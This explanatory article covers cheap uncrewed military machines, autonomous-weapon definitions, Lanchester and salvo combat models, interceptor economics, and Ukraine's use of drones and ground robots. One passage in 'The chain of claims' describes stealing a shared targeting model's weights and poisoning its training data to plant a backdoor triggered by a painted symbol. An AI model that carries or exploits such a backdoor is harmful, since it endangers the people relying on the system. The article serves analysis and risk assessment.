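# Replaceable robot armies, arms races and machine-against-machine warfare

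## What a replaceable robot army is

A replaceable robot army is an armed force, or part of one, whose machines are uncrewed, cheap enough to lose and built fast enough to replace. The machines may fly, sail or drive. Those that drive are called ground robots, or uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs), whether or not they carry weapons. People steer most of these machines today over radio, satellite or fibre-optic links, but a growing number also carry software that recognises objects or guides part of an attack. The same program can run on thousands of machines at once. No country has replaced its soldiers with such a force, but the war in Ukraine, which uses up thousands of small drones a month, has brought the idea into defence budgets and arms-control talks.

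### Expendable and attritable machines

Military planners call a machine expendable if it goes out on a single mission and does not come back. They call it attritable if it normally comes back and goes out again, but costs so little that a commander can accept losing it. *Attritable Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Milonas, Knight and Hundman, 2024) reproduces a US Air Force scale on which an expendable aircraft flies once and is certain to be lost, an attritable aircraft flies between 1 and 100 times, and a "sophisticated" one flies repeatedly and costs a great deal, with few losses acceptable.

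The American Switchblade 600 is expendable. A soldier launches it from a tube, it can track a vehicle beyond the operator's line of sight, and it destroys itself along with its target. It is a loitering munition, also called a one-way attack drone, and reportedly costs around $100,000. The XQ-58A Valkyrie, a jet-powered drone that the Air Force's research laboratory developed with the company Kratos, is attritable. It needs no runway, and a crew retrieves it after a mission from where it came down.

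An expendable drone costs its full price on every mission, while the cost of flying an attritable aircraft depends on how often it is lost, which varies from one battlefield to another. If the risk of loss on each flight is *p*, the aircraft makes 1/*p* flights on average, so each flight costs *p* times its price, plus fuel, repairs and the recovery crew. Suppose the aircraft costs $3 million. If defenders shoot it down on one flight in fifty, the average loss per flight is $60,000, which is less than the price of a Switchblade. If they shoot it down on one flight in five, the average loss is $600,000, the price of six Switchblades.

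A lost machine also leaves wreckage for the enemy. According to Milonas and colleagues, the Pentagon first used "attritable" in a programme document in 1999. It applied the word to the Predator drone because the aircraft cost less than $3.5 million and its loss over enemy territory would give away no sensitive technology. Current machines may give away secrets when lost, however cheap they are. Small Wars Journal's *Addressing and Amending “Attritability” of Unmanned Vehicular Systems* (2026) points out that they carry sensors, mission data and AI software, all of which an enemy can study.

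There is no settled definition of "attritable". In 2020 the Air Force suggested a range of $2 million to $20 million per aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The House of Representatives later tried to cap the price of attritable drones that fly beside crewed fighters at $10 million, but the final law left the cap out. Milonas and colleagues count an Army reconnaissance drone that starts at about $39,800 as attritable. As late as July 2026, an essay in Small Wars Journal found no definition in US statute, regulation or formal policy. The essay proposes that a loss is acceptable only if industry can replace the machines as fast as combat uses them up. Whether a machine is replaceable therefore depends as much on factory output as on price. At $35,000 each, the essay's figure for the American LUCAS attack drone, an army that loses 10,000 a month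 needs $350 million a month to replace them. It also needs the chips, motors and explosives, and a shortage of one component can make even a cheap drone hard to replace.

### From remote control to autonomous attack

A machine's price does not determine whether a person picks its targets. With a remotely controlled weapon, a person picks them throughout. The pilot of an FPV (first-person-view) drone, a small aircraft that often carries explosives into its target, watches its camera feed and steers it by hand until impact. The pilot can lose control during the final descent, when it matters most, if a jammer drowns out the radio signal or a hill blocks it.

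Automated final guidance addresses that problem. The pilot finds the target and marks it on the screen. Software then tracks it from one camera frame to the next and steers towards it, even after the link is lost. The pilot still chooses the target. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it can engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* bases the whole distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons on this selection.

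The US defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Weapons that a supervisor can override still count. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who launches such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where.

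The hard cases involve groups of possible targets. An operator might mark the three trucks at a particular crossroads or send the drone after any truck in a valley, and the software does much the same work either way. In September 2026 the chair of the United Nations expert group on these weapons distinguished the two. If the people who plan or carry out the attack have themselves identified a particular formation, they have chosen the target. But if they have named only a class of objects and the system determines which to attack, the weapon fits the group's working description of a lethal autonomous weapon.

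The chair added that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. Just Security reads the American definition as covering a weapon that is both able and authorised to select targets. On these readings, a drone whose commander has switched off its autonomous mode could count as an autonomous weapon under the Geneva description but not under the American definition.

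The American categories are based on the human operator's role, not on how advanced the machine is (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A software update can therefore move a drone from one category to another without any change to the airframe. This is one reason why a presidential order of June 2026, described in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons and requires a review every year after that.

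A robot can be expendable without being autonomous, like most FPV drones. The Phalanx gun, which has protected warships since the 1970s, is the reverse. It can find and shoot at an incoming missile without waiting for a person, but it stays bolted to its ship for years. Autonomy does not require artificial intelligence, as Anews points out; a sensor and a fixed rule can be enough. A swarm is a group of machines that coordinate with one another so that nobody has to steer each one separately, though it may still wait for a person to approve its attack.

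### What a trained model is

Software that recognises a tank in a camera image usually contains a trained model, which is a long calculation. The model takes the colour and brightness of every pixel, multiplies and adds these values through many layers, and produces an answer such as "tank, upper left, 93 per cent". The learned numbers in the calculation are the model's weights.

Training sets the model's weights, which usually start as random numbers. Engineers feed the model thousands of images in which people have marked the tanks, measure the error in each answer, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error and *η* sets the size of the step. After many rounds, the model can also identify tanks in new images, provided they resemble the training images.

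This labour produces a file. A compact vision model might have 10 million weights. At two bytes each, they fill 20 megabytes, about as much as a handful of photographs, and a technician can load them into a new drone in seconds. Each new drone needs its own small computer, but the model needs no further training. By contrast, the US Army takes about 22 weeks to train each infantry recruit.

When a soldier dies, the army also loses what that soldier had learned in combat, except for what comrades picked up. Destroying one drone deletes nothing from the others, and if the drone sent back its camera images before it crashed, engineers can use them to fine-tune the existing model, which means training it further to change how it behaves. They can then distribute the new weights to every machine in the fleet.

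In this sense, the mind of such a machine is as replaceable as its body, although "mind" is too strong a word for a model that finds vehicles in pictures, which is only one part of a soldier's job. The first copy is also expensive, because somebody has to gather the images, label them and test the result. And when a person flies the drone, the skill belongs to the pilot, who can't be copied. A shared model is one trained model copied into many machines, so that all of them perceive and decide alike, which means they also make the same mistakes. If a certain pattern of netting hides a truck from one drone, it will probably hide the truck from all of them.

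### From the teletank to Ukraine

Uncrewed weapons predate the computers that now guide them. In the 1930s the Soviet army fitted light tanks with radio receivers so that a crew in a second tank, some hundreds of metres behind, could drive them by remote control. It sent these "teletanks" into battle against Finland in the winter of 1939–40. Each one needed a crewed tank to control it, so the saving in soldiers was modest.

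Germany's Goliath, in service from 1942, was a knee-high tracked vehicle that carried at least 60 kilograms of explosives. A soldier steered it through a trailing cable, drove it under a tank or against a bunker and detonated the explosives. German factories built more than 7,000. It was slow, and an enemy could stop it by cutting the cable, but like the fibre-optic attack drones of the 2020s, it was mass-produced, controlled by cable and used only once.

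Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition from the 1980s, attacks radars without an operator approving the particular target. It circles over an area until its receiver picks up a radar signal that matches one in its memory, then dives onto the transmitter. The Harpy is an autonomous weapon by the American test, though it was built decades before trained vision models became small enough for a drone.

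The Predator, which first flew in 1994, was by contrast reusable. It stayed aloft for many hours, and crews on the ground flew it over satellite links, later from other continents. The United States armed it with missiles in 2001. Officials have used the words "attritable" and "autonomous" loosely. The 1999 Pentagon document that called the Predator attritable also described it as a system that "operates autonomously", although a pilot was at the controls.

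The new element after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was scale. Workshops on both sides turned hobby racing drone parts into first-person-view (FPV) weapons for a few hundred dollars each, and ground robots followed for supply runs and some combat. According to Small Wars Journal, forces in Ukraine used up more than 10,000 FPV and other tactical drones a month during intense fighting, and production capacity was heading toward hundreds of thousands a month. Most of these machines depend on a human pilot as much as the Goliath did. Trained models have come into use for final guidance, when the radio link is weakest.

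### The chain of claims

The case that replaceable robot armies are dangerous, even to the states that own them, combines six claims. Armed forces adopt the machines in place of soldiers. One attraction is a favourable cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side spends to destroy or stop a weapon divided by what the weapon cost the other side. Rivals then respond in kind. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival less safe and prompt it to arm. With fewer of their own soldiers at risk, governments find it easier to start wars.

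The next claim is that an adversary could get the software by stealing the weights of a shared model, or by adapting an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. The adversary might instead corrupt the other side's model. In data poisoning, the attacker plants examples in the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. This can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a symbol painted on a roof.

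The fighting then becomes machine-against-machine warfare, in which uncrewed systems on both sides destroy one another, whether or not people steer them. The clearest example is an interceptor drone, which is built to destroy other drones in flight. Finally, the machines act and react before the people responsible for them can judge what is happening and stop it.

Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true. An army may buy hundreds of thousands of robots and keep just as many soldiers. Two states may both arm because of what they saw in Ukraine, not in reaction to each other. A government that risks few of its own troops may still avoid war because it fears missile strikes on its cities. A stolen model may be useless without the sensors it was trained to use, and a fight between drones may be no faster than the human pilots controlling them.

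If each of the six claims had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be about 26 per cent. But the danger can arise without all six being true. Someone could steal a model even if war had not become easier to start, and two states with a few hundred autonomous weapons each could end up in a crisis by accident without an arms race first.

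## How cheap machines trade against expensive ones

Whether many cheap robots can beat a few good ones depends on how the two sides fight. In *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out the arithmetic for soldiers with rifles, and analysts still start from his equations when they compare a large force with a smaller but better one.

### Lanchester's square law and linear law

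Suppose *A* cheap robots fight *B* costly machines, and every machine can see and aim at the enemy. Each costly machine destroys *b* robots an hour. Each robot destroys *a* costly machines an hour, where *a* is a small fraction. Each side's losses then depend only on how many enemies are shooting at it:

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

Multiplying the first equation by *aA* and the second by *bB* makes the right-hand sides equal, so *aA* d*A*/d*t* = *bB* d*B*/d*t*. Integrating over time gives the square law:

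*aA*² − *bB*² = constant

If *aA*² is larger than *bB*² at the start, the difference stays positive and the costly machines run out first.

An extra machine adds fire and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets, while a better weapon only adds fire. Lanchester imagined a machine-gunner whose fire is as effective as that of sixteen riflemen. An army would need 250 such gunners to replace a battalion of 1,000 riflemen. With a quarter as many targets, the enemy would aim four times as much fire at each man, so each gunner would last a quarter as long and be worth only four riflemen.

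The linear law describes fights in which the larger force gains no such double advantage. In a line of swordsmen, each man faces one opponent, however many comrades wait behind him. The same law holds when both sides fire blindly into an area, because a bigger force is then easier to hit. For blind fire the equations become d*A*/d*t* = −*bAB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aAB*, with *a* and *b* now measured per target. Dividing the first by the second gives d*A*/d*B* = *b*/*a*. The two sides therefore lose machines in a fixed proportion, and *aA* − *bB* stays constant.

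If 1,000 cheap robots fight 100 costly machines, the sides are even under the square law when *a* × 1,000² = *b* × 100², so each costly machine has to be 100 times as effective as a robot. Under the linear law, they are even when *a* × 1,000 = *b* × 100, so each costly machine has to be only ten times as effective. If the costly machines are 50 times as effective, the robots win under the square law with about 707 left. Under the linear law, the costly machines destroy all 1,000 robots with only 20 losses.

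To match the robots that the same budget would buy, a machine that costs ten times as much as a robot has to be ten times as effective under the linear law and a hundred times as effective under the square law. Effectiveness here includes toughness, so a machine that shoots ten times as fast as a robot and survives ten times as many hits is a hundred times as effective.

### Which law fits a real battle

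*The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) assigns the square law to direct fire and the linear law to hand-to-hand combat and indirect fire. Drone warfare mixes these conditions. Several FPV pilots can attack one tank in the open, which favours numbers, but a pilot hidden in a cellar is much harder to aim at. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) calls the mixed case the ambush model, in which one side picks its targets while the other can only fire into an area. A small hidden force can then hold off a much larger exposed one.

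Timing matters too, because a swarm that arrives piecemeal loses its advantage. In one of Lanchester's examples, 1,000 soldiers fight an equally good army of 1,000 that arrives in two halves. They destroy the whole army and lose 293 men, 134 of them against the first half. If the 1,000 robots come in ten separate waves of 100, the sum of the squares falls from 1,000,000 to 100,000, and the costly machines need to be only ten times as effective as the robots, the same as under the linear law.

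Crewed aircraft do not seem to have followed the square law either. In the Royal Air Force's journal *Air Power Review*, Horwood, MacKay and Price tested the law against data from several air campaigns. They found no sign of it in air combat, but they did find a consistent asymmetry between attack and defence.

Simulated drone swarms behave in ways that neither law describes. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) simulates one swarm attacking another. Once the defenders' weapon range drops below a critical distance, the attacking swarm performs as if it were 10 to 100 times larger. The finding comes from a single scenario with fixed rules of flight, but it suggests that a cheap machine can be too limited for greater numbers to compensate.

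Small modelling choices also change the answer. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) calculates how many defenders are needed to hold off 50 attackers that have longer-ranged weapons. One version of the model gives 21, and two others give about 52 and 65. The low figure is an artefact, because attackers in that version keep swerving away from defenders they have already destroyed, an effect the paper calls "ghost herding".

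Kasapoğlu raises a more basic objection in *Ukraine's Drone War*, a Hudson Institute report from mid-2026. Lanchester treated the coefficients *a* and *b* as constants, but a drone's value in Ukraine varies with the pilot's skill, the jamming, the terrain and the latest software. The equations can show how strongly a result depends on force size, but they cannot predict a battle whose coefficients change every few weeks.

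### Why one-way drones arrive as a salvo

Both of Lanchester's laws describe fighters who keep shooting as long as they survive, but a one-way attack drone strikes only once. The Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that Russia also builds, flies hundreds of kilometres to a target such as a power station. Many Shaheds arrive close together, the defenders shoot down as many as they can, and the rest explode.

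Naval analysts had already met this problem with anti-ship missiles. Hughes (1995), in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, replaced the steady stream of gunfire with separate exchanges of missiles. If *A* attacking ships each launch *α* accurate missiles, and *B* defending ships each stop *z* of them, then *αA* − *zB* missiles get through. Dividing by *x*, the number of hits that puts one ship out of action, gives the defenders' losses:

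Δ*B* = −(*αA* − *zB*)/*x*

Losses cannot fall below zero or exceed the number of ships present.

In a drone raid on a city, the number of drones that get through is the number that arrive minus the number the defence can stop. If the defence can stop 500 and 600 arrive, 100 get through. The first 500 use up the defence but destroy nothing, and each one after that is a hit. Increasing the raid from 600 to 700 drones, or by one sixth, therefore doubles the damage.

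An attacker gets more drones through by saving them for one large raid if the defence is limited by how many it can intercept in a night, but not if it is limited by its total stock of interceptors. Suppose launchers and crews can manage 500 interceptions a night. They would stop every drone in two raids of 300 on successive nights, but a single raid of 600 would get 100 through. If the limit is instead a stock of 500 interceptors that nobody refills, 100 drones get through whether the attacker sends 600 at once or 300 on each of two nights.

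Real defences do not have such a clean threshold, because some drones get through even when the defence has a shot for every one. If each of 500 drones has a 10 per cent chance of getting through, about 50 will do so on average. *A stochastic salvo model for naval surface combat* (Armstrong, 2005) added chance to Hughes's equations. In a later test against 486 simulated scenarios, Armstrong found the revised model worked well even for small battles, but less well when the missiles tended to succeed or fail together.

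That exception matters for machines that share software. If each of 500 interceptions has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, usually between about 37 and 63 drones will get through. If instead a shared fault disables every interceptor one night in ten, the average is still 50 a night, but all 500 drones get through on that one night and none on the other nine.

### What it costs to stop a Shahed

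A Shahed drone costs about $35,000, and American Patriot and THAAD interceptors cost between $4 million and $12 million each, according to The Week's *A killer robot revolution*. If a crew fires one interceptor at each drone, the cost-exchange ratio is about 114 to 1 against the defender at the lower price and about 343 to 1 at the higher. Firing two to be sure of a hit doubles both ratios.

Other estimates give different ratios, but the interceptor still costs more than the drone. Kasapoğlu puts the drone at $20,000 to $30,000, the German IRIS-T missile at $450,000 and the most expensive Patriot missile, the PAC-3, at about $3.7 million. At those prices, even the IRIS-T costs at least 15 times as much as its target. Russia launched more than 8,000 Shahed-type drones and decoys at Ukrainian cities in May 2026. Firing one PAC-3 at each would have cost nearly $30 billion.

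This drain on missiles led to a search for something cheaper, according to *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine’s Air Defences*, from the British defence institute RUSI. Ukraine turned to interceptor drones, which ram the Shahed or explode beside it. The National (2026) gives a price for the Sting, one of the best known. The P1-Sun's price is less certain, as Tom's Hardware's *US and Gulf states race for Ukrainian interceptor drones* puts it at a third of the figure in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026*. The maker of the STRILA cut the drone's price in January 2026, UNITED24 Media reports. The Merops, from a company founded by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, costs several times more, according to DroneXL (2026), but steers itself once a pilot has brought it within sight of the target.

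| Interceptor | Price per shot | Price divided by that of a $35,000 Shahed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot or THAAD missile | $4–12 million | 114–343 | The Week |
| IRIS-T missile | $450,000 | 13 | Kasapoğlu |
| Merops drone | $15,000 | 0.43 | DroneXL |
| P1-Sun drone | $1,000–3,000 | 0.03–0.09 | Tom's Hardware; Euromaidan Press |
| STRILA drone | $2,300 | 0.07 | UNITED24 Media |
| Sting drone | $2,100 | 0.06 | The National |

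With a Sting, the cost ratio goes from 114 to 1 against the defender to about 17 to 1 in the defender's favour. Misses reduce this advantage but don't eliminate it. If an interceptor hits with probability *p*, the average cost per kill is its price divided by *p*. A Sting breaks even if one in 17 hits. A Merops has to hit 43 per cent of the time, well below the 95 per cent that a Ukrainian official has claimed for it at its best.

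Russia can respond by sending cheaper or faster drones. The Gerbera, a simpler Russian drone, costs no more than $10,000, so a Merops used to destroy one costs at least one and a half times as much as its target. The STRILA reaches 350 km/h, but DroneXL (2026) notes in a separate report that neither it nor the Sting can catch the jet-powered Shahed-238. The defender needs a faster interceptor or a missile to stop that drone.

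The price of a shot also excludes the cost of radars, crews and aircraft. When Gerbera drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, NATO countries sent up F-16 and F-35 fighters against them. According to Kasapoğlu, an hour of F-35 flight costs more than one Gerbera.

Jeremy Binnie, a missile specialist at the defence intelligence company Janes, told The National that defenders should compare a missile's price with the value of what the drone would otherwise destroy, rather than with the drone's price. By that measure, a $3 million missile that saves a hospital is a bargain. In general, a shot is worth taking if the chance that it prevents the hit, multiplied by the value of the drone's target, exceeds the missile's price.

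Binnie's argument is right for any single shot, but it depends on having enough missiles left for later attacks. A Patriot fired at a Shahed can't be used against a ballistic missile, which no Sting can stop. According to The Week, repeated Iranian raids in 2026 badly depleted American stocks of Patriot and THAAD interceptors, although the defenders shot down most of the drones. When missiles are that scarce, the cost of firing one is the damage from whatever it would have stopped later, which can be far more than $4 million.

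### Whether quantity wins

The US Air Force argues for greater numbers under the name "affordable mass". Layton, writing for the Lowy Institute in 2023, described the fear behind it, that China would win a war over Taiwan through quantity even if the United States had better equipment. The Pentagon had just announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of robots cheap enough to lose in combat within two years. Layton pointed to simulations in which large swarms could decide such a war in America's favour.

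Under the square law, losing robots before the fight weakens a force much more than an equal percentage loss in their accuracy. If a jammer brings down 700 of 1,000 robots on the way, the remaining 300 have 9 per cent of the original fighting strength (0.3² = 0.09). If all 1,000 arrive but jamming cuts each one's effectiveness by 70 per cent, the force keeps 30 per cent of its strength. An attacker therefore has good reason to pay more for a drone that reliably arrives, such as a fibre-optic one, which radio jammers cannot stop.

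Lanchester's basic equations also leave out reinforcements, which can matter more than the starting numbers in a long war. Suppose 100 costly machines face a swarm of 1,000 cheap robots, and each costly machine destroys two robots a day. A factory can keep the swarm at 1,000 for as long as it delivers 200 robots a day. If it delivers only 100, the swarm shrinks by 100 a day at first and will disappear unless it destroys the costly machines quickly.

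The defender also has to build enough machines. The STRILA's maker produces about 100 interceptors a day, or some 3,100 a month. Even if each one brought down a drone, that would cover less than 40 per cent of the drones and decoys that Russia launched in May 2026. Other companies make interceptors too, but a defender has to spread them across the places it protects. A STRILA has a tactical range of 14 kilometres, so one stationed in Odesa can't defend Kharkiv, and a raid can overwhelm one city while interceptors sit unused around another.

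Many of these factories depend on China. Kasapoğlu reports that China controls 80 to 90 per cent of the world drone market, makes 90 per cent of neodymium magnets of the kind used in motors, and processes or produces about two-thirds of the world's lithium. Nearly all uncrewed systems in the Ukraine war contain Chinese parts or materials. Drones with American or European components cost much more, and some of the alternative factories would take years to build. A Chinese export ban could therefore make cheap drones both more expensive and scarcer. Even at three times its present price, a Sting would cost less than a fifth as much as a Shahed, but its maker might not be able to get the motors to build it.

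The evidence supports using many cheap machines instead of a few expensive ones only if the cheap ones are good enough to reach and damage the target, arrive together, and are built about as fast as the enemy destroys them. Ukraine's interceptors are good enough against an ordinary Shahed, but not against the jet-powered version.

### Whether drones are a military revolution

In *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems* (US Army War College, 2026), Mandle argues that drones have changed tactics but not strategic outcomes. Ukraine gained an early lead, but Russia then built its own drone arsenal and kept attacking with infantry. He adds that countermeasures are catching up and that most drones still need people to control them. He sees a continuing contest between getting aircraft through defences and detecting them. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), by Antonio Calcara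 and co-authors, made a similar case based on fighting in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh.

Lanchester's equations show how a weapon can speed up the fighting without changing who wins. If drones triple both *a* and *b*, each side loses the same number of machines as before, but three times as fast, under either law. A new weapon changes who wins only if it helps one side more than the other, and a cheap weapon that both sides can copy may not do so for long.

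Mandle's evidence on the tactical effect is weaker. He cites reports that FPV drones account for only 10 to 15 per cent of destroyed vehicles in Ukraine, usually after a mine or missile has already stopped them. Kasapoğlu attributes about 40 per cent of combat-damaged vehicles in 2024 to FPV strikes and drone-dropped munitions, and a reported 60 to 70 per cent by early 2025. Part of the gap may come from counting damaged vehicles as well as destroyed ones, and part probably comes from the age of Mandle's examples, which run to about December 2024. He also relayed forecasts that both sides would have to discuss peace terms in 2025, with a Russian victory with heavy losses the likely result, but the war was still going on in mid-2026.

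The Black Sea is the best counterexample to his claim about strategy. Ukraine had almost no navy left by March 2022, and Russia could blockade the ports around Odesa. Most of Ukraine's grain left through those ports, and grain had brought in 41 per cent of the country's trade revenue the year before. Ukraine attacked with small explosive boats that crews on shore steered by satellite. By 2026, Kasapoğlu writes, Ukrainian forces had destroyed or damaged roughly 30 per cent of the naval force centred on the Black Sea Fleet, and Russian warships could no longer move freely. Anti-ship missiles contributed to this. But Russia had costly ships to lose and Ukraine had hardly any, so copying the boats could not restore the balance as copying FPV drones had on land.

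Mandle accepts that fully autonomous swarms could still revolutionize warfare, because they would act too fast for weapons under human control to stop them. The war in Ukraine has not yet tested this, because people still fly or supervise most of the drones there.

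## How far robots have replaced soldiers, and what still ties them to people

In Ukraine, ground robots have taken over many of the trips soldiers used to make to and from the front line, but much less of the fighting. The last few kilometres of a supply route are the most dangerous. Trucks bring ammunition and water to a distribution point in the rear, pickups and motorcycles take them further, and soldiers carry them the rest of the way on foot, exposed to attack by Russian drones (Bidochko, 2026, *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*). Some soldiers have had to walk as far as 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions. A robot can haul 200 to 300 kilograms over the same ground, and nobody dies if a drone hits it on a supply run.

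### The Defence Ministry's mission count

Ukrainian units made 7,511 supply and evacuation runs with ground robots in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, according to the Defence Ministry. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) gives the ministry's original August figure of 25,143. The ministry has since revised that figure slightly, and the updated series is in *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site Слово и дело.

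| Month (2026) | Supply and evacuation missions | Change from previous month |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | |
| February | 7,960 | +6% |
| March | 9,072 | +14% |
| April | 11,028 | +22% |
| May | 14,059 | +27% |
| June | 16,663 | +19% |
| July | 19,935 | +20% |
| August | 25,136 | +26% |
| September | 28,491 | +13% |
| October | 31,398 | +10% |

These add up to 171,253 missions in ten months. Growth was fastest between April and August and slowed in the autumn. October averaged about 1,000 missions a day along a 1,200-kilometre front, or less than one per kilometre per day.

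In Infobae's *Los drones terrestres ucranianos cumplieron en octubre 31.398 misiones en la guerra* (2026), the ministry describes all of October's missions as logistics and evacuation, so the count leaves out combat. Units log each successful run in Delta, the army's battlefield-awareness software, and earn "e-points", according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). They can spend the points on more drones, robots and jammers in an online military shop.

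This reward gives units a reason to log runs they might once have left out, and perhaps to split one load into two trips. Some of the growth may therefore come from better record-keeping. Failed runs earn nothing and are not in the series, so it can't show how many robots Ukraine loses per trip. The ministry, which checks the entries itself, has an interest in showing that the programme works.

The tonnage figures also point to rapid growth, though they are hard to reconcile. Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief, said ground robots delivered nearly 300 tonnes to Ukrainian units in October 2025 (Interfax-Ukraine, *Syrsky*, 2025). According to Bidochko, the 3rd Assault Brigade alone went from 30 tonnes a month in January 2025 to 300 tonnes a month in January 2026. One brigade is unlikely to have matched the whole army's total within three months, so the two sources probably counted differently.

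In some units, robots now do most of the transport. Bidochko reports that they handle up to 90 per cent of deliveries in the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment, and that the 3rd Assault Brigade says it uses them for every evacuation of wounded and dead soldiers. Elsewhere, heavy aerial drones bring in almost all the food, water and ammunition.

Combat makes up only about 2 per cent of ground-robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which is best known for its armed robots. Supply and evacuation make up about 95 per cent. If every unit used its robots in these proportions, about 660 of October's 31,398 runs would have been combat missions. The real number is probably lower, because the brigade's robot-assault unit, NC13, is one of the leaders in this kind of fighting.

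### Six robots for one soldier

Bidochko describes a Ukrainian soldier who spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. His side lost six ground robots trying to fetch him. The seventh completed a 64-kilometre mission and brought him back alive.

An armed ground robot costs between $10,000 and $30,000, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026). At those prices, the six lost robots cost $60,000 to $180,000 in total, though unarmed robots may well be cheaper. If a four-person rescue team had faced the same odds on each attempt, six failures could have killed 24 rescuers to save one person, and few commanders would have sent even a second team.

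Replaceable machines let a commander keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If each robot sent to rescue a soldier has a one-in-seven chance of success, a single robot would probably fail, but seven would give a 66 per cent chance of rescue and twenty would give 95 per cent.

The formula holds only if the odds stay the same from one attempt to the next, but the operators may learn where the mines are, and the Russians may learn which route the robots take. The case is also a poor guide to how such rescues usually go, because armies publicise successful rescues more than those in which the robots run out or the soldier dies first.

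Other robots survive long enough to count as attritable. One Ukrainian unit made 18 supply trips in a month with a single Termit robot, which spent 88.5 hours on the move, according to the Lowy Institute. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a Bizon robot drove about 12 kilometres each way to collect a wounded soldier, on a route commanders considered too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle. The trip took 12 hours. An FPV drone hit the robot and its crew briefly lost contact with it, but the soldier survived.

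### Which robot assault came first

Ukrainian units and officials have announced several "firsts" for attacks without infantry. Some appear to conflict, partly because clearing a position, capturing its defenders and holding the ground afterwards are different achievements.

The first all-drone assault on Russian positions took place in December 2024 near Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region. The Khartiia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard gave its drone units a week to organise an assault without infantry. The Counteroffensive's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025) describes ground robots carrying machine guns or explosives, large copters that dropped bombs, and FPV drones, one of which carried an assault rifle. The crews rehearsed three times and moved the machines to their starting points 48 hours before the attack, which took one or two hours. Russian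 FPV drones failed to hit the attacking machines, but one ground robot got stuck in the mud.

Just under 100 people planned, piloted and supported an attack with about 30 drones, or roughly three people per machine. Each drone had its own pilot, and the brigade used no swarm technology. The machines replaced soldiers in the assault, but infantry moved in and secured the position once the ground robots had finished. Ukrainian troops still held it when the account appeared two months later.

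NC13's claim dates from the summer of 2025. Its commander, Mykola Zinkevych, told CNN that two Russian soldiers had surrendered to ground robots and drones whose pilot was miles from the front line. He called it the first time that anyone had stormed a position and taken prisoners without infantry. Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko note in *‘Robots don’t bleed’* that this is hard to corroborate. The claim doesn't contradict Khartiia's, because Khartiia reported no prisoners and sent infantry in afterwards.

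In another operation, NC13 held a defensive position with a single Droid TW 12.7, a ground robot with a heavy machine gun, and kept Russian troops from passing a road junction for 45 days. According to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026), this happened in the summer of 2025 and the operator was about 10 kilometres away. Drones overhead watched for movement and sent the operator target data, according to Small Wars Journal.

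The robot needed regular help during its 45 days. Kirichenko (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* that it needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, which would mean about 22 services. Either a crew went out to it under threat of attack, or it drove back and left the junction to the drones for a while. The evidence also comes from interested parties. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun*, Zinkevych told the story in an interview with DevDroid, the robot's manufacturer. A month later, the Ukrainian army's news agency, ArmyInform, published its own version in *Our terminator* (2025), with a video that the corps had released.

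On 13 April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that, for the first time in the war, Ukraine had taken an enemy position using only unmanned systems. According to Washington Examiner's *Ukraine’s all-robot land attack captures Russian position in historic first* (2026), he said that the Russians had surrendered and that Ukraine had used no infantry and suffered no losses. He did not identify the operation. 404 Media suggested that he might have meant Khartiia's assault, but the surrender and the absence of infantry fit NC13's account better. If he meant either, the operation had taken place at least eight months before his announcement.

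Assaults of this kind had become more common by then. In 2026, Khartiia cleared a position near Kupiansk without sending anyone onto the battlefield and reported about ten Russian dead. In a statement to United24 Media, the unit credited the dozens of planners, operators, engineers and mechanics behind the machines. A Khartiia company also attacked a school building whose windows Russian troops had covered with nets to keep out exploding drones. According to the Deccan Herald, it sent robots through a snowstorm at night, one with thermobaric rockets and another with more than 500 pounds of explosives, while drivers steered them through relays from a distant city.

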